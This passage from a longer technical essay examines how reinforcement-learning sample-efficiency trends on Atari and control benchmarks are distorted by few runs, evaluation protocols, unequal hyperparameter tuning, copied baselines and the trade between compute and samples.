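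These results concern scores after a fixed number of samples, but they also apply to training curves, which consist of such scores. Many of the curves Dorner used come from very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Rainbow paper, the source of seven of his Atari curves, reported results from a single run. They also re-examined nine algorithms for pixel-based control, seven of which are in Dorner's data. Most did not consistently rank above the algorithms that their papers claimed to beat. This is a reason to distrust the short doubling times on the Control Suite, where several of these algorithms set records within two years. A series of records is also biased because it selects the luckiest of many noisy results.

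### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues propose two remedies that work with few runs. One is the interquartile mean from the previous section. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of the 260 scores, while the median depends on two games. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected median by 5 percentage points and the expected interquartile mean by 0.6.

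The other remedy is to publish an interval instead of a single number, using a method named the stratified bootstrap. It treats the existing runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there are in the data, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean, or another aggregate, from the drawn runs.
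3. Repeat this many times (Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000).
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means drawing within each game, so every game keeps its weight. On Atari 100k, the method gave reliable intervals with ten runs per game, but the intervals from three runs were too narrow.

A forecaster can apply the same procedure to sample counts if the individual training curves are available, but not if the plot shows only their average. The forecaster draws whole curves instead of final scores, averages them, notes where the average crosses the threshold, and repeats. This gives a range, such as 600,000 to 1.1 million steps. Some of the averaged curves may never reach the threshold, and the forecaster should report how many, since dropping them would make the algorithm look faster than it is.

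### How many runs a reliable ranking takes

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. They tested eight standard algorithms on fourteen classic problems small enough to allow about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each problem. The results closely approximated the true performance. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets of each size, from 10 to 1,000 runs, and checked how often the bootstrap intervals contained the true values.

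When every problem had equal weight, the intervals needed at least 100 runs per problem to be reliable. Even then they were about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. Jordan and colleagues also tried an "adversarial" weighting, chosen so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights suited it. Identifying the best algorithm under this weighting could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm was clearly better on every problem.

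Jordan and colleagues required 100 runs, while ten were enough for Agarwal and colleagues, because the two groups used different standards. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, and they averaged all scores instead of discarding the extremes. They also tested final performance on simple problems, so their run counts do not carry over directly to Atari.

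A trend also requires less precision than a ranking. If sample efficiency has improved tenfold, a 30% error in one reading matters little. But many records improve on the previous one by much less, and a handful of runs is too few to tell whether such an improvement is real.

Some recent experiments are still small. One comparison in *NASDAQ*, from 2026, uses five runs on each of six control tasks and gives 95% intervals. On Hopper, MR.Q scored 2,699 (2,245 to 3,179) and an older method scored 2,853 (1,837 to 3,637). Dorner's higher threshold for Hopper, 3,000 points, lies inside both intervals, so five runs are not enough to determine whether either algorithm reaches that score by the end of training, let alone how many samples it needs. The comparison also uses a newer version of Hopper than Dorner did. The intervals let readers see the uncertainty, but one paper cannot show what is usual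 in 2026.

### Changes in evaluation protocol

Researchers can turn the same training run into quite different scores. A fairly safe method is to average the scores from the end of training. The CURL paper instead evaluated its agent ten times during training and reported the highest result, which was higher than DER's score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way the CURL paper had scored CURL, DER did far better than CURL's published result. Their 100 runs strongly favoured DER when both agents were scored the same way.

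For each game, the SUNRISE paper took the highest score from eight hyperparameter combinations. To see how much this selection alone could raise scores, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a hyperparameter that had no effect on training and kept the best score for each game across eight values of it. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER.

Plotting the best score so far also distorts the curve, because the plot can never fall and one lucky evaluation above the threshold keeps it there. If such plots become more common over time, the trend will look faster than it is. Random actions during evaluation can have the opposite effect, lowering the curve and delaying the crossing. DrQ's code made the agent act at random 5% of the time during evaluation, compared with 0.1% in the standard setting.

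### When the curve and the table disagree

The end of a paper's training curve should roughly match the final score in its results table, so readers can check one against the other. Dorner found that Atari curves rarely reached the maximum performance that the papers reported. Random noise cannot explain this, because it would put the curve above the table's score about as often as below it. One likely reason is that the tables give the score of the best agent found during training, while the curves may include exploratory random actions.

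The gap was similar for most algorithms, but it was the second largest for DQN, the earliest in the series. If DQN's curve is too low, it crosses the threshold too late, and all later progress looks larger. For example, suppose a reader takes 200 million frames from DQN's curve when the true figure is 140 million, and the record three years later is 20 million. The estimated doubling time is then 10.8 months instead of 12.8.

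Mixing the two kinds of data, for instance by taking the early sample counts from curves and the later ones from tables, is not a sound way to fix this. Dorner used the higher score, usually the one from the table, when curve and table conflicted in his plot of Atari scores against samples. That is reasonable if he treats every algorithm alike, but it puts papers that print only a curve at a disadvantage.

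Tables can also disagree. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) gives a median score of 10.2% of human level on Atari 100k for SimPLe, the method for which researchers created the benchmark. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, give 14.4%. Both papers give 20.4% for OTRainbow, so its score is either twice SimPLe's or 1.4 times as high, depending on the table. Single games can differ much more. SimPLe's score on Krull is 78% of human level in the first table and about 276% when calculated from the raw scores in the second.

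*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, by Ye and colleagues, also reports two sets of scores for its algorithm, EfficientZero, the first algorithm to exceed the human median on Atari 100k. The abstract, both in the paper and on the NeurIPS page, gives a median of 109.0% and a mean of 194.3%. But a results table in one version of the paper, labeled as based on 32 seeds, gives a median of 116.0% and a mean of 190.4%. A forecaster should record which version a number comes from and avoid combining the median from one with the mean from another.

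Seven percentage points would hardly affect a trend, but the scores for individual games show how fragile the median is. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th highest scores. In the table these are Pong at 117.0% and Q*bert at 115.1%, so the median is 116.0%. The next highest score is Freeway's 73.6%. If EfficientZero had scored lower on Q*bert than on Freeway, the median would have dropped to 95%, and the algorithm would not have passed the human median.

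## Checking reported results against reproduced runs

Developers usually chose settings to get a high final score, so a published training curve may overstate how many samples an old algorithm needs. Finding the minimum requires rerunning the algorithm with other settings.

Dorner did not attempt to check reported results against reproduced runs, and cited *Reproducibility of benchmarked deep reinforcement learning tasks for continuous control* (Islam et al., 2017) and *Deep reinforcement learning that matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) on how hard it is to replicate results in this field. Other researchers have rerun some of the older Atari algorithms, and in one case new settings reduced the samples needed more than tenfold.

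### How unequal tuning steepens a trend

Poor tuning distorts a trend only if it affects some algorithms more than others. If every paper reported four times as many samples as its algorithm needed, the ratios between papers would still be correct, and so would the doubling time. The trend becomes too steep when early papers overstate the number of samples by a larger factor than later ones.

Suppose an early algorithm reaches the score threshold after 40 million samples, but could have reached it after 10 million with settings chosen for sample efficiency. Three years later, researchers who care about sample efficiency publish an algorithm that takes 5 million samples and could have taken 4 million. The reported results show an eightfold improvement and a doubling time of 12 months. With both algorithms at their best, the improvement is 2.5-fold and the doubling time is 27 months.

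Dorner thought that interest in sample efficiency had probably grown over the period he studied. He doubted that this had distorted his trends much, because his early data points did not lie far above the fitted lines. That check would catch a sudden change in priorities, which would bend the points away from a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but it could miss a gradual change that made the line steeper without bending it.

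Results for the DrQ algorithm suggest that even strong baselines may have settings unsuited to short training runs. DrQ shifts each stored image by up to four pixels whenever it reuses it, which makes individual images harder for the network to memorise. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) compared DrQ with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard control algorithm. They gave SAC the simulator state and treated its score as an upper bound for agents that learn from images. After 100,000 steps, DrQ scored higher than SAC on Finger Spin (901 against 672) and Cheetah Run (344 against 228). An agent that has the exact state should be able to do at least as well as one that must infer it from images. SAC's settings may have suited longer training, although DrQ's image shifts also gave it a kind of extra training data that SAC lacked.

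### Retuning Rainbow

The best-documented case is Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. Its developers published it in 2017 with settings for 50 million steps per game. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides adapted it to 100,000 steps. Later papers call this version DER, for data-efficient Rainbow.

| Setting | Rainbow, 2017 | DER, 2019 |
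|---|---|---|
| Steps between updates | 4 | 1 |
| Steps before the first update | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Steps of actual reward used in each update | 3 | 20 |
| Image-processing layers in the network | 3 | 2 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |
| Updates within 100,000 steps (calculated) | 20,000 | 98,400 |

With the 2017 settings, Rainbow doesn't start learning until a fifth of the way through a 100,000-step run, and then updates its network once every four steps. DER makes almost five times as many updates from the same number of samples.

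van Hasselt and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately. Going back to one update every four steps made the agent much worse. Keeping that schedule and making each update four times as large did not make up for the loss. The number of reward steps mattered too, but less: 10 worked about as well as 20, while 5 was much worse. They did not isolate the effects of the smaller network and the higher learning rate, so one cannot attribute the whole gain to more frequent updates. Nor had they tuned the algorithm exhaustively, and they expected that further tuning would make it more efficient still.

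*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) went further, with eight updates per step, or 32 times the original rate. This version, OTRainbow ("overtrained Rainbow"), reached a median of 20.4% of human level on the 26 games of Atari 100k. The paper also includes scores from longer training runs of Rainbow with its original settings. The median calculated from these scores is below 16% after a million steps and above 60% after two million. The original therefore needed between 10 and 20 times as many samples as OTRainbow to reach 20.4%, which agrees with Dorner's estimate of more than tenfold.

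A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings, or about three years of progress at Dorner's doubling time of 11 months. A twentyfold improvement is almost four years. The gain came from new settings for a 2017 algorithm, but a forecaster could easily attribute it to years of new ideas.

Neither retuned version is among the thirteen curves behind the 11-month figure, so they did not inflate it directly. Dorner included them only in his plot of score against samples. The 11-month trend also covers 57 games and much larger budgets, where retuning might save less. But the trend includes the original Rainbow and several relatives of DQN that also store and reuse samples, and Dorner thought it plausible that such algorithms would gain about as much from retuning.

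More updates do not always help. The same 2020 paper reports results for DQN trained for 2.5 million steps on 25 games, with an update at every step instead of every fourth. In its table, the extra updates raised the score on 16 games and lowered it on nine. These results also serve as a check on another method, episodic backward update (EBU), which learns from whole episodes by working back from the end. EBU beat standard DQN on 20 of the 25 games but beat DQN with extra updates on only 14. In Atlantis, EBU scored more than four times as much as standard DQN, but DQN with extra updates scored more than twice as much as EBU.

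### What remained of SimPLe's advantage

Rainbow was retuned in response to SimPLe (simulated policy learning), a method from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. SimPLe trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, then trains the agent in this simulation. It generates 15.2 million simulated steps from about 100,000 real ones. In the original comparison, Rainbow needed at least twice as many samples to match SimPLe on more than half of the 26 games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. SimPLe's developers had tuned Rainbow for this comparison, but for a budget of a million steps, because few people had tested such algorithms with fewer steps.

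van Hasselt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to doubt that the simulation was responsible. Rainbow stores real steps and learns from them repeatedly, which also gives it practice without new samples. A learned simulation that starts from stored screens can at best reproduce what really happened next, and usually it makes mistakes. Replaying the real steps should then work at least as well, provided that the agent gets enough updates.

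In their experiment, the retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps, was about 25% ahead after 100,000, and won on 17 of the 26 games. However, they had used scores from the first version of SimPLe's paper, and SimPLe's developers later improved those scores. Against the improved scores, the retuned Rainbow and OTRainbow each won on 13 games and lost on 13. In the final version of their paper, SimPLe's developers acknowledged that the methods performed comparably.

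| Algorithm after 100,000 steps | Median of human level | Mean of human level (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow as tuned by SimPLe's developers | 2.3% | 11% |
| SimPLe, improved version | 10.2% | 37% |
| OTRainbow | 20.4% | 29% |

Neither OTRainbow nor SimPLe is clearly better. OTRainbow has twice SimPLe's median, but SimPLe has the higher mean because of large leads in Boxing and Crazy Climber. SimPLe's large advantage over older methods disappeared, however. It had looked five to ten times as sample-efficient as Rainbow with its 2017 settings, which needs between 500,000 and a million steps to reach SimPLe's median. On Freeway, the game with the largest claimed advantage, OTRainbow scored 25 points and SimPLe 16.7.

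A forecaster who only tracks records would see the number of samples fall sharply in 2019 with or without SimPLe. But the reruns show that much of the drop came from researchers starting to care about small budgets, which can only happen once. Dorner still credits learned simulations with an important part of the progress in continuous control.

### Rankings that reverse with the sample budget

SimPLe's developers chose Rainbow for their comparison because it was among the best algorithms at large budgets. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that this was a common mistake. Researchers working with small budgets compared their methods with the algorithms that performed best at 200 million frames, assuming without saying so that these would also be the best of the older algorithms at 400,000 frames.

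Korkmaz proves that the order can reverse, using a result by Zanette and colleagues (2020) about regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during training compared with perfect play. In a simplified setting, the lowest regret one can guarantee is roughly proportional to

d√K + √d × I × K

where K is the number of episodes, d is the number of features the agent uses to estimate future reward, and I measures how badly those features fit the problem. The first term is the cost of learning. It is larger for a model with many features but grows slowly. The second is the cost of a poor fit. It grows in proportion to K because the agent repeats the same mistakes however long it trains.

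Suppose a small model has 10 features, a large one has 100, and the large model fits better, so √d × I is 0.1 for the small model and 0.01 for the large one.

| Episodes | Regret of the small model | Regret of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 1 million | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 million | 10.1 million | 2 million |

The small model is better up to a million episodes, and the large one is better after that. Korkmaz plots similar cases in which the ranking of several models at under 1,000 episodes has completely reversed by 500,000.

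The theorem applies to agents that estimate reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas deep networks learn their own features. It is also a worst-case result, proving only that the large model does this badly at first on some problem. It therefore shows that rankings can reverse, but not that they usually do. Korkmaz's stronger conclusion, that performance at large budgets carries no information about performance at small ones, does not follow.

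A second argument concerns C51 and its successors QR-DQN and IQN, which learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. Korkmaz shows that if two actions differ by ε in average reward, an error of size ε in the learned distribution can make the agent rank them wrongly. Learning a distribution over k possible values to within ε takes about k/ε² samples. With C51's 51 values and ε = 0.1, that is about 5,100 samples for a single action in a single situation. This is again a worst case, because an agent can learn the wrong distribution and still get the average right.

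### A 2016 baseline and DrQ

Korkmaz then trained seven older algorithms on Atari 100k. One was dueling DQN from 2016, which splits the network's estimate into the value of the situation and the advantage of each action. The three algorithms that learn distributions were published after it.

| Algorithm | Median of human level | Mean of human level |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% |
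| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% |
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% |

Dueling DQN has by far the best median here, although C51 is stronger at 200 million frames. By the mean, dueling DQN is slightly behind both C51 and Double DQN, so whether it beats C51 here depends on the aggregate. QR-DQN and IQN do poorly by both median and mean.

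Korkmaz uses the dueling result to reassess DrQ, whose Atari version builds on the dueling network. DrQ's developers reported a median 82% higher than DER's and 35% higher than OTRainbow's. The original DrQ implementation's median is only 11% higher than that of Korkmaz's dueling DQN. Dueling DQN's median is 15% higher than that of a later DrQ reimplementation by Agarwal and colleagues. These differences imply medians of about 26% for the original and 20% for the reimplementation.

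The 82% and the 11% are gains over different algorithms, so they do not contradict each other. But if median scores at small budgets doubled every 23 months, as they did at 200 million frames, an 82% gain would equal about 20 months of progress, and an 11% gain less than four.

Two details weaken the criticism of DrQ. The 2020 version of the DrQ paper compares DrQ with the algorithm it builds on, although Korkmaz states that DrQ's developers made no such comparison. The paper plots that algorithm as Efficient DQN and reports that adding image shifts improves results significantly. Efficient DQN combines the dueling network with Double DQN and multi-step rewards, so it closely resembles Korkmaz's baseline.

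Korkmaz also ran all the small-budget baselines with DrQ's hyperparameters. This makes the comparison between DrQ and dueling DQN fairer, but DrQ's developers had chosen those settings for an agent with a dueling network. The settings may suit C51 or IQN much less well. Giving every algorithm the same settings doesn't tune them equally, and part of dueling DQN's lead in the table may come from that difference in tuning.

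### Copied baseline scores

Many papers do not rerun the algorithms they compare against. Kostrikov and colleagues took the control scores of five competing methods from the papers that introduced those methods. The OTRainbow paper copied the scores of SimPLe and of the Rainbow version tuned by SimPLe's developers. Van Hasselt and colleagues also copied SimPLe's scores, which became outdated when SimPLe's developers improved them.

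The practice appears to continue in Korkmaz's table of new runs from 2026, which does not include DrQ. The comparison with DrQ seems to rely on medians from the 2021 publications. The two DrQ medians differ by almost 30%, and DrQ beats dueling DQN with only one of them.

Copying a reported score saves computation, but it preserves whatever settings and mistakes went into the original. It can also hide differences in which steps the papers count. Kostrikov and colleagues note that SLAC, a competing method on the control tasks, used 100,000 exploration steps that its reported step counts leave out. Its 391 points on Cheetah Run "after 100,000 steps" therefore took about 200,000, while DrQ's 344 points took 100,000. Dorner found that accounting for uncounted SLAC samples barely changed his doubling times, but he added only 10,000 steps, so his check may understate the effect.

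A forecaster should trace each baseline score back to the experiment that produced it and record it once, since five papers that print the same number may all be repeating one measurement. If a paper reran the baseline, the new score is valuable even when the paper's own algorithm is of no interest.

### Which way the errors push

Not all of these errors exaggerate progress. Some hide it, most obviously when a strong algorithm has no usable training curve.

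| Source of error | Effect on the measured rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers tuned early algorithms for final score and later ones for few samples | Too fast | Rainbow needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples after retuning |
| The best old algorithm at large budgets stands in for the best one at small budgets | Too fast | Dueling DQN's median was more than twice C51's on Atari 100k |
| The oldest curve lies below the algorithm's true performance | Too fast | DQN had the second-largest gap between curve and final score |
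| Samples spent on tuning do not count | Too fast if tuning has increased | Retraining OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, took under a third as long as the original training, during which its developers kept changing the network |
| A strong recent algorithm has no training curve | Probably too slow | MuZero reached a median of 731% in 2019, but Dorner could not obtain its curves |
| An older result leaves out some samples | Too slow | SLAC's uncounted exploration steps |
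| Recent algorithms also have room for tuning | Too slow | DER's developers expected further gains |
| Some papers use one group of settings for many tasks, others tune for a few | Either | Dorner found that tuning practices varied widely for control tasks |
| The literature search finds recent papers more easily than old ones | Either | Dorner ran extra searches for papers from 2019 and 2020 |

Most of these effects have no known size, so adding them up is impossible. MuZero's missing curve could matter a lot or not at all. A high score after 200 million frames does not prove that an algorithm passed DQN's score early, as LASER's unusually straight curve showed. Unequal tuning is the only error in the table for which reruns have shown an effect of tenfold or more. On present evidence, Dorner's Atari trend therefore more likely overstates than understates how fast the algorithms themselves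 improved. Nobody will know by how much until someone retunes the algorithms in the trend.

### A partial reproduction

Dorner suggested repeating his study with reproduced runs on a subset of algorithms. Rerunning everything at the original scale would take a great deal of computing time. In 2015, DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames. At that speed, five runs on each of 57 games would take more than seven years of machine time, before any tuning. Faster hardware reduces this, but every algorithm in the series would need its own set of runs.

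A smaller study could cover only the algorithms that set records and the oldest baseline, since these largely determine the slope. It could use the 26 games of Atari 100k and proceed as follows:

1. Implement all the algorithms in one code base. The OTRainbow paper did this with an existing framework, Dopamine, so that its versions of DQN and Rainbow differed only in their settings.
2. Run each algorithm with its original settings and check that it roughly matches the published curve. Otherwise, a programming error could look like a weakness of the algorithm.
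3. Give every algorithm the same number of tuning trials on a few games, and choose the settings that reach the score threshold with the fewest samples. The trials should include the replay ratio, the number of updates per sample, since this mattered so much for Rainbow.
4. Measure the sample counts with new runs on the remaining games. Reusing the tuning runs would reward lucky settings.
5. Fit the trend twice, once with the original settings and once with the tuned ones.

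Step 3 takes 1,440 runs, with six algorithms, 20 trials per algorithm, and two runs per trial on each of six tuning games. Step 4 adds 1,200, with ten runs per algorithm on each of the other 20 games. A run of 100,000 steps takes about three to five hours on one graphics processor, according to Agarwal and colleagues' figures. If every run lasts 200,000 steps, steps 3 and 4 would take roughly 700 to 1,040 days on one processor, or six to nine weeks on sixteen. Settings with many updates per sample would take longer, and step 2 would add to the total. An algorithm that fails to reach the threshold within 200,000 steps gets a lower bound instead of a sample count.

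Retuning only the oldest baseline and the latest record-holder would take a third as much compute. It would show whether the overall slope holds when both are tuned equally, but not what happened in the years between. Either version would have to exclude SimPLe because a single run takes more than three weeks, according to the OTRainbow paper. Five runs on each of the 26 games would take over seven years on one machine.

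Existing runs could reduce the number of new runs needed. Dorner found no comprehensive collection of results in 2021, but Agarwal and colleagues have since released runs for DER, OTRainbow and DrQ. Public archives such as Open RL Benchmark may contain more. These runs can replace step 4 only for the settings their creators used, and they cannot replace the tuning.

Giving algorithms the same number of trials does not guarantee that they are equally well tuned. An algorithm with ten hyperparameters is harder to tune in 20 trials than one with four, and today's researchers know more about some algorithms than others. Publishing the best result after 5, 10 and 20 trials would help readers judge whether the tuning was sufficient. If the number of samples needed is still falling steeply at 20 trials, the study has not yet found the algorithms' best performance.

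### Whether retuning gives old algorithms too much credit

One objection to this design is that it gives old algorithms the benefit of later knowledge. Nobody who used Rainbow in 2017 had OTRainbow's settings, and finding them was a form of progress. Korkmaz's dueling baseline has the same problem, because it combines a 2016 network with hyperparameters from a paper first published in 2020. The baseline's median of 23% was a fair standard for DrQ to beat in 2020, but it does not show what anyone could have achieved in 2016.

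The objection is correct if the aim is to describe how many samples practitioners needed in each year, in which case the retuned Rainbow should be dated to 2019. If the aim is to measure how much the algorithms improved, each should be run with the best settings known today.

In the example at the start of this section, the samples needed fell from 40 million to 5 million. Equal tuning showed that better algorithms accounted for a factor of 2.5 and better settings for the remaining factor of 3.2. The full eightfold improvement belongs in a history of the field, but a forecaster needs the two factors separately because they may not continue at the same rate. Dorner expected diminishing returns from tuning and pointed out that good hyperparameters often do not carry over to new tasks.

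A compromise is to limit each algorithm to settings that researchers had tried by the time it was published, or within a year or so. This would still allow some extra updates for Rainbow, because Holland and colleagues tested DQN with additional updates in 2018, a year before the data-efficient version of Rainbow appeared. However, they were studying simulated practice, not trying to set a record.

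## Separating better algorithms from more compute

An agent can often reach a score with fewer samples if it does more computation on each one. OTRainbow, the most heavily retuned version of Rainbow, needed far fewer samples than the original to reach the same median, but it used more compute, making about 800,000 updates compared with the original's 250,000 to 500,000.

An algorithm can reach a given score with different combinations of samples and compute, which form a curve. A better algorithm shifts the curve, so it needs fewer samples for the same compute. Using more compute with an old algorithm only moves along its curve. Both lower the record for fewest samples, but if compute stopped growing, only a better algorithm would lower it further.

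### How compute replaces samples

The simplest method is to raise the replay ratio, so that each stored sample contributes to more updates. DQN and the original Rainbow have a replay ratio of 0.25, DER uses 1, and some later agents use 8 or 16. Another method is to use a larger network, which can learn more from the same data but needs more compute per update. An agent can also learn a model of the game and practise in it, as SimPLe does, or use it to search through possible sequences of moves before acting, as EfficientZero does.

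The trade of compute for samples is easiest to see when researchers run one algorithm at two replay ratios. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) reports such runs of its algorithm, BBF, on 55 Atari games. BBF roughly matched DQN's final score after 100,000 steps at a replay ratio of 8, and before 200,000 steps at a replay ratio of 2. The first run made about 800,000 updates and the second fewer than 400,000, so the higher ratio saved up to half of the samples and at least doubled the compute. At Dorner's doubling time of 11 months, halving the samples looks like 11 months of progress, even though the algorithm here is the same.

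### Why more updates used to make agents worse

At the start of training, an agent has few samples, and with a high replay ratio it trains on them so many times that its network overfits. Nikishin and colleagues called this problem the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The damage lasts because the agent uses what it has learned so far to collect its next samples. After many updates, a network also becomes worse at learning anything new, which researchers call a loss of plasticity.

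*AltNet* (2025) found that SAC did better on Control Suite tasks at a replay ratio of 8 than at 1, but much worse at 32. When Nikishin and colleagues ran SAC at ratios of 128 and 256, it scored close to zero.

To fix this, they reset part or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored samples. The reset network then trains on a larger and more varied set of samples than the first one had, without the agent having to collect them again. With resets, SAC achieved reasonable scores even at 128 and 256.

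D'Oro and colleagues built on this in 2023. For SAC, they reset all the networks, as *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) describes. For Atari, they reset the last layers completely but moved the image-processing layers only 20% of the way towards random weights. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, this allowed replay ratios of up to 16 without losing performance.

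Resets make the agent temporarily forget how to do its task. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) reports the resulting collapses in performance on several tasks, and on a physical robot they could be dangerous. Some later methods avoid resets. One of those listed in the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) keeps the network's internal values and weights within a stable range and works at up to five updates per sample.

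Resets are hard to classify as either a better algorithm or more compute, because they are a new idea but most of their benefit appears only with additional updates, which require more compute.

### What BBF scaled, and what it cost

BBF starts from SR-SPR, the SPR algorithm with D'Oro and colleagues' resets. Schwarzer and colleagues replaced its three-layer image network with a 15-layer one, made every layer four times as wide, and set the replay ratio to 8. When they only widened SR-SPR's network, its score peaked at one to two times the default width and collapsed at larger widths.

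Several other changes made the larger network usable:

- The resets move the image-processing layers 50% of the way towards random weights instead of 20%.
- After each reset, the number of steps of actual reward in an update falls from 10 to 3 over the first 10,000 updates. Many steps make learning fast and few steps make it accurate, so the agent gets some of both.
- Over the same period, the agent gives increasing weight to distant rewards.
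- A penalty on large weights (weight decay) reduces overfitting.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed the components one at a time, with 15 runs per game. Resets were clearly important, and so was SPR's extra training task, in which the network predicts how it will itself represent later screens. Weight decay helped more at a replay ratio of 8 than at 2. The agent also needed a slowly changing copy of the network to calculate the targets for its updates. Many earlier Atari 100k agents had left out this copy. The design choices generally helped on 29 games outside the benchmark, so they were not merely tuned to its 26 games.

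| Algorithm | Interquartile mean on Atari 100k | Replay ratio | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 34% | 2 | About 1 (estimated) |
| SR-SPR | 63% | 16 | 6 |
| EfficientZero | 102% | 1.2, with batches eight times as large as BBF's | 34 |
| BBF | 105% | 8 | 5 |

GPU-hours are running time multiplied by the number or share of GPUs used. BBF, for example, takes ten hours on half of an A100, or five GPU-hours. The SPR figure is one eighth of SR-SPR's, plus some overhead, assuming that compute is proportional to the number of updates. EfficientZero also needs about 512 CPU cores, while BBF needs one. EfficientZero's four GPUs may not be the same type as BBF's, and Schwarzer and colleagues claim only that BBF reduces runtime at least fourfold compared with EfficientZero.

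BBF and EfficientZero are too close to rank, because EfficientZero was run three times per game and has the higher median score (112% against 92%). But BBF reaches about the same score with the same number of samples and much less compute. A record of sample efficiency alone would show no progress between them.

From SPR to BBF, the score tripled while compute rose perhaps fivefold, so we can't tell from these two results alone how much the algorithm improved. Comparing BBF with IRIS, which learns inside a simulated version of the game, is clearer. IRIS takes 84 GPU-hours to process its 100,000 steps. At a replay ratio of 2, BBF beat IRIS's score within 50,000 steps, which take about 0.6 GPU-hours. BBF therefore needed half the samples and less than a hundredth of the compute.

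### A fitted exchange rate

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange between samples and compute directly. They studied value-based agents, which learn to estimate the future reward from each action, as DQN and SAC do. On four Gym tasks and a set of Control Suite tasks, they found that

samples needed = F × (1 + (R/c)^(−a))

where R is the replay ratio and the other letters are fitted constants. F is a floor, the number of samples the agent would need even with unlimited updates. For SAC on Gym, c is 4.02 and a is 0.69. For BRO, a newer agent with a larger network, c is 0.45 and a is 0.74 on the Control Suite. The floor varies by task, from 24,000 samples for balancing a pole to 380,000 for making a humanoid figure stand.

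The compute needed is roughly

10 × N × B × R × samples needed

where N is the number of parameters in the network and B is the batch size, meaning the number of stored steps in each update. The 10 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each stored step. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate both fall as the replay ratio rises, because smaller batches reduce overfitting and smaller adjustments preserve plasticity. With these formulas, one can calculate what a higher replay ratio saves and costs.

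| Replay ratio | Gym: samples | Gym: compute | Control Suite: samples | Control Suite: compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 73% | 115% | 86% | 124% |
| 4 | 55% | 140% | 77% | 161% |
| 8 | 45% | 181% | 72% | 217% |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 28% | no limit | 64% | no limit |

On Gym, raising the replay ratio from 1 to 8 saves a little over half of the samples for less than twice the compute. After that, the returns diminish quickly. Raising the ratio can reduce the samples SAC needs by at most a factor of 3.6 relative to a ratio of 1, and for BRO the limit is 1.6. A better algorithm could lower the minimum number of samples needed at any replay ratio.

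Rybkin and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts results outside the range used to fit it. On Gym, they fitted their hyperparameter rules at replay ratios from 1 to 8 and applied them at 0.5 and 16. They also left out either the two ratios that needed the most compute or the two that needed the most samples, and predicted the results at those ratios from the others. They plotted the predictions next to the measured values but gave no average error.

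Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added the size of the network:

samples needed = F + (a/R)^α + (b/N)^β

The formula's reported error on four difficult control tasks averaged 10.0% for the settings used to fit it, 14.9% for settings in between, and 18.0% for settings outside the range. An 18% error in a sample count is about a quarter of a doubling, or less than three months at a doubling time of 11 months. This is small compared with the other errors in a trend.

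Fu and colleagues also compared ways of using the same amount of compute. Raising only the replay ratio required 26% more samples on average than the best combination of replay ratio and network size, and enlarging only the network required 11% more. An estimate of the value of compute based on the replay ratio alone will therefore be somewhat too low.

These formulas should not be extrapolated far. They imply that more updates always help at least a little, but *AltNet*'s results for SAC at a replay ratio of 32 show that more updates can hurt performance. The tests also cover only simulated control with a few agents, and on Gym the highest replay ratio was just 32 times the lowest.

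### If compute grows more slowly

Suppose the record for a task falls from 1 million samples to 250,000 in two years, so sample efficiency doubles every 12 months. The old algorithm used a replay ratio of 1 and made 1 million updates, while the new one used a ratio of 8 and made 2 million. For simplicity, assume that both use the same network and batch size and follow the Gym curve above, except that their floors differ.

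| Comparison | Old algorithm's samples | New algorithm's samples | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 12 months |
| Both limited to 1 million updates | 1,000,000 | 349,000 | 16 months |
| Both limited to 2 million updates | 587,000 | 250,000 | 19 months |

If compute per run stops growing, the forecaster should use one of the slower rates. Over five years, the number of samples needed falls 32-fold at the published rate, but only about 14-fold and 8-fold at the slower ones. The two matched comparisons differ because extra updates could help the old algorithm more than the new one, which was already closer to the minimum number of samples it could need.

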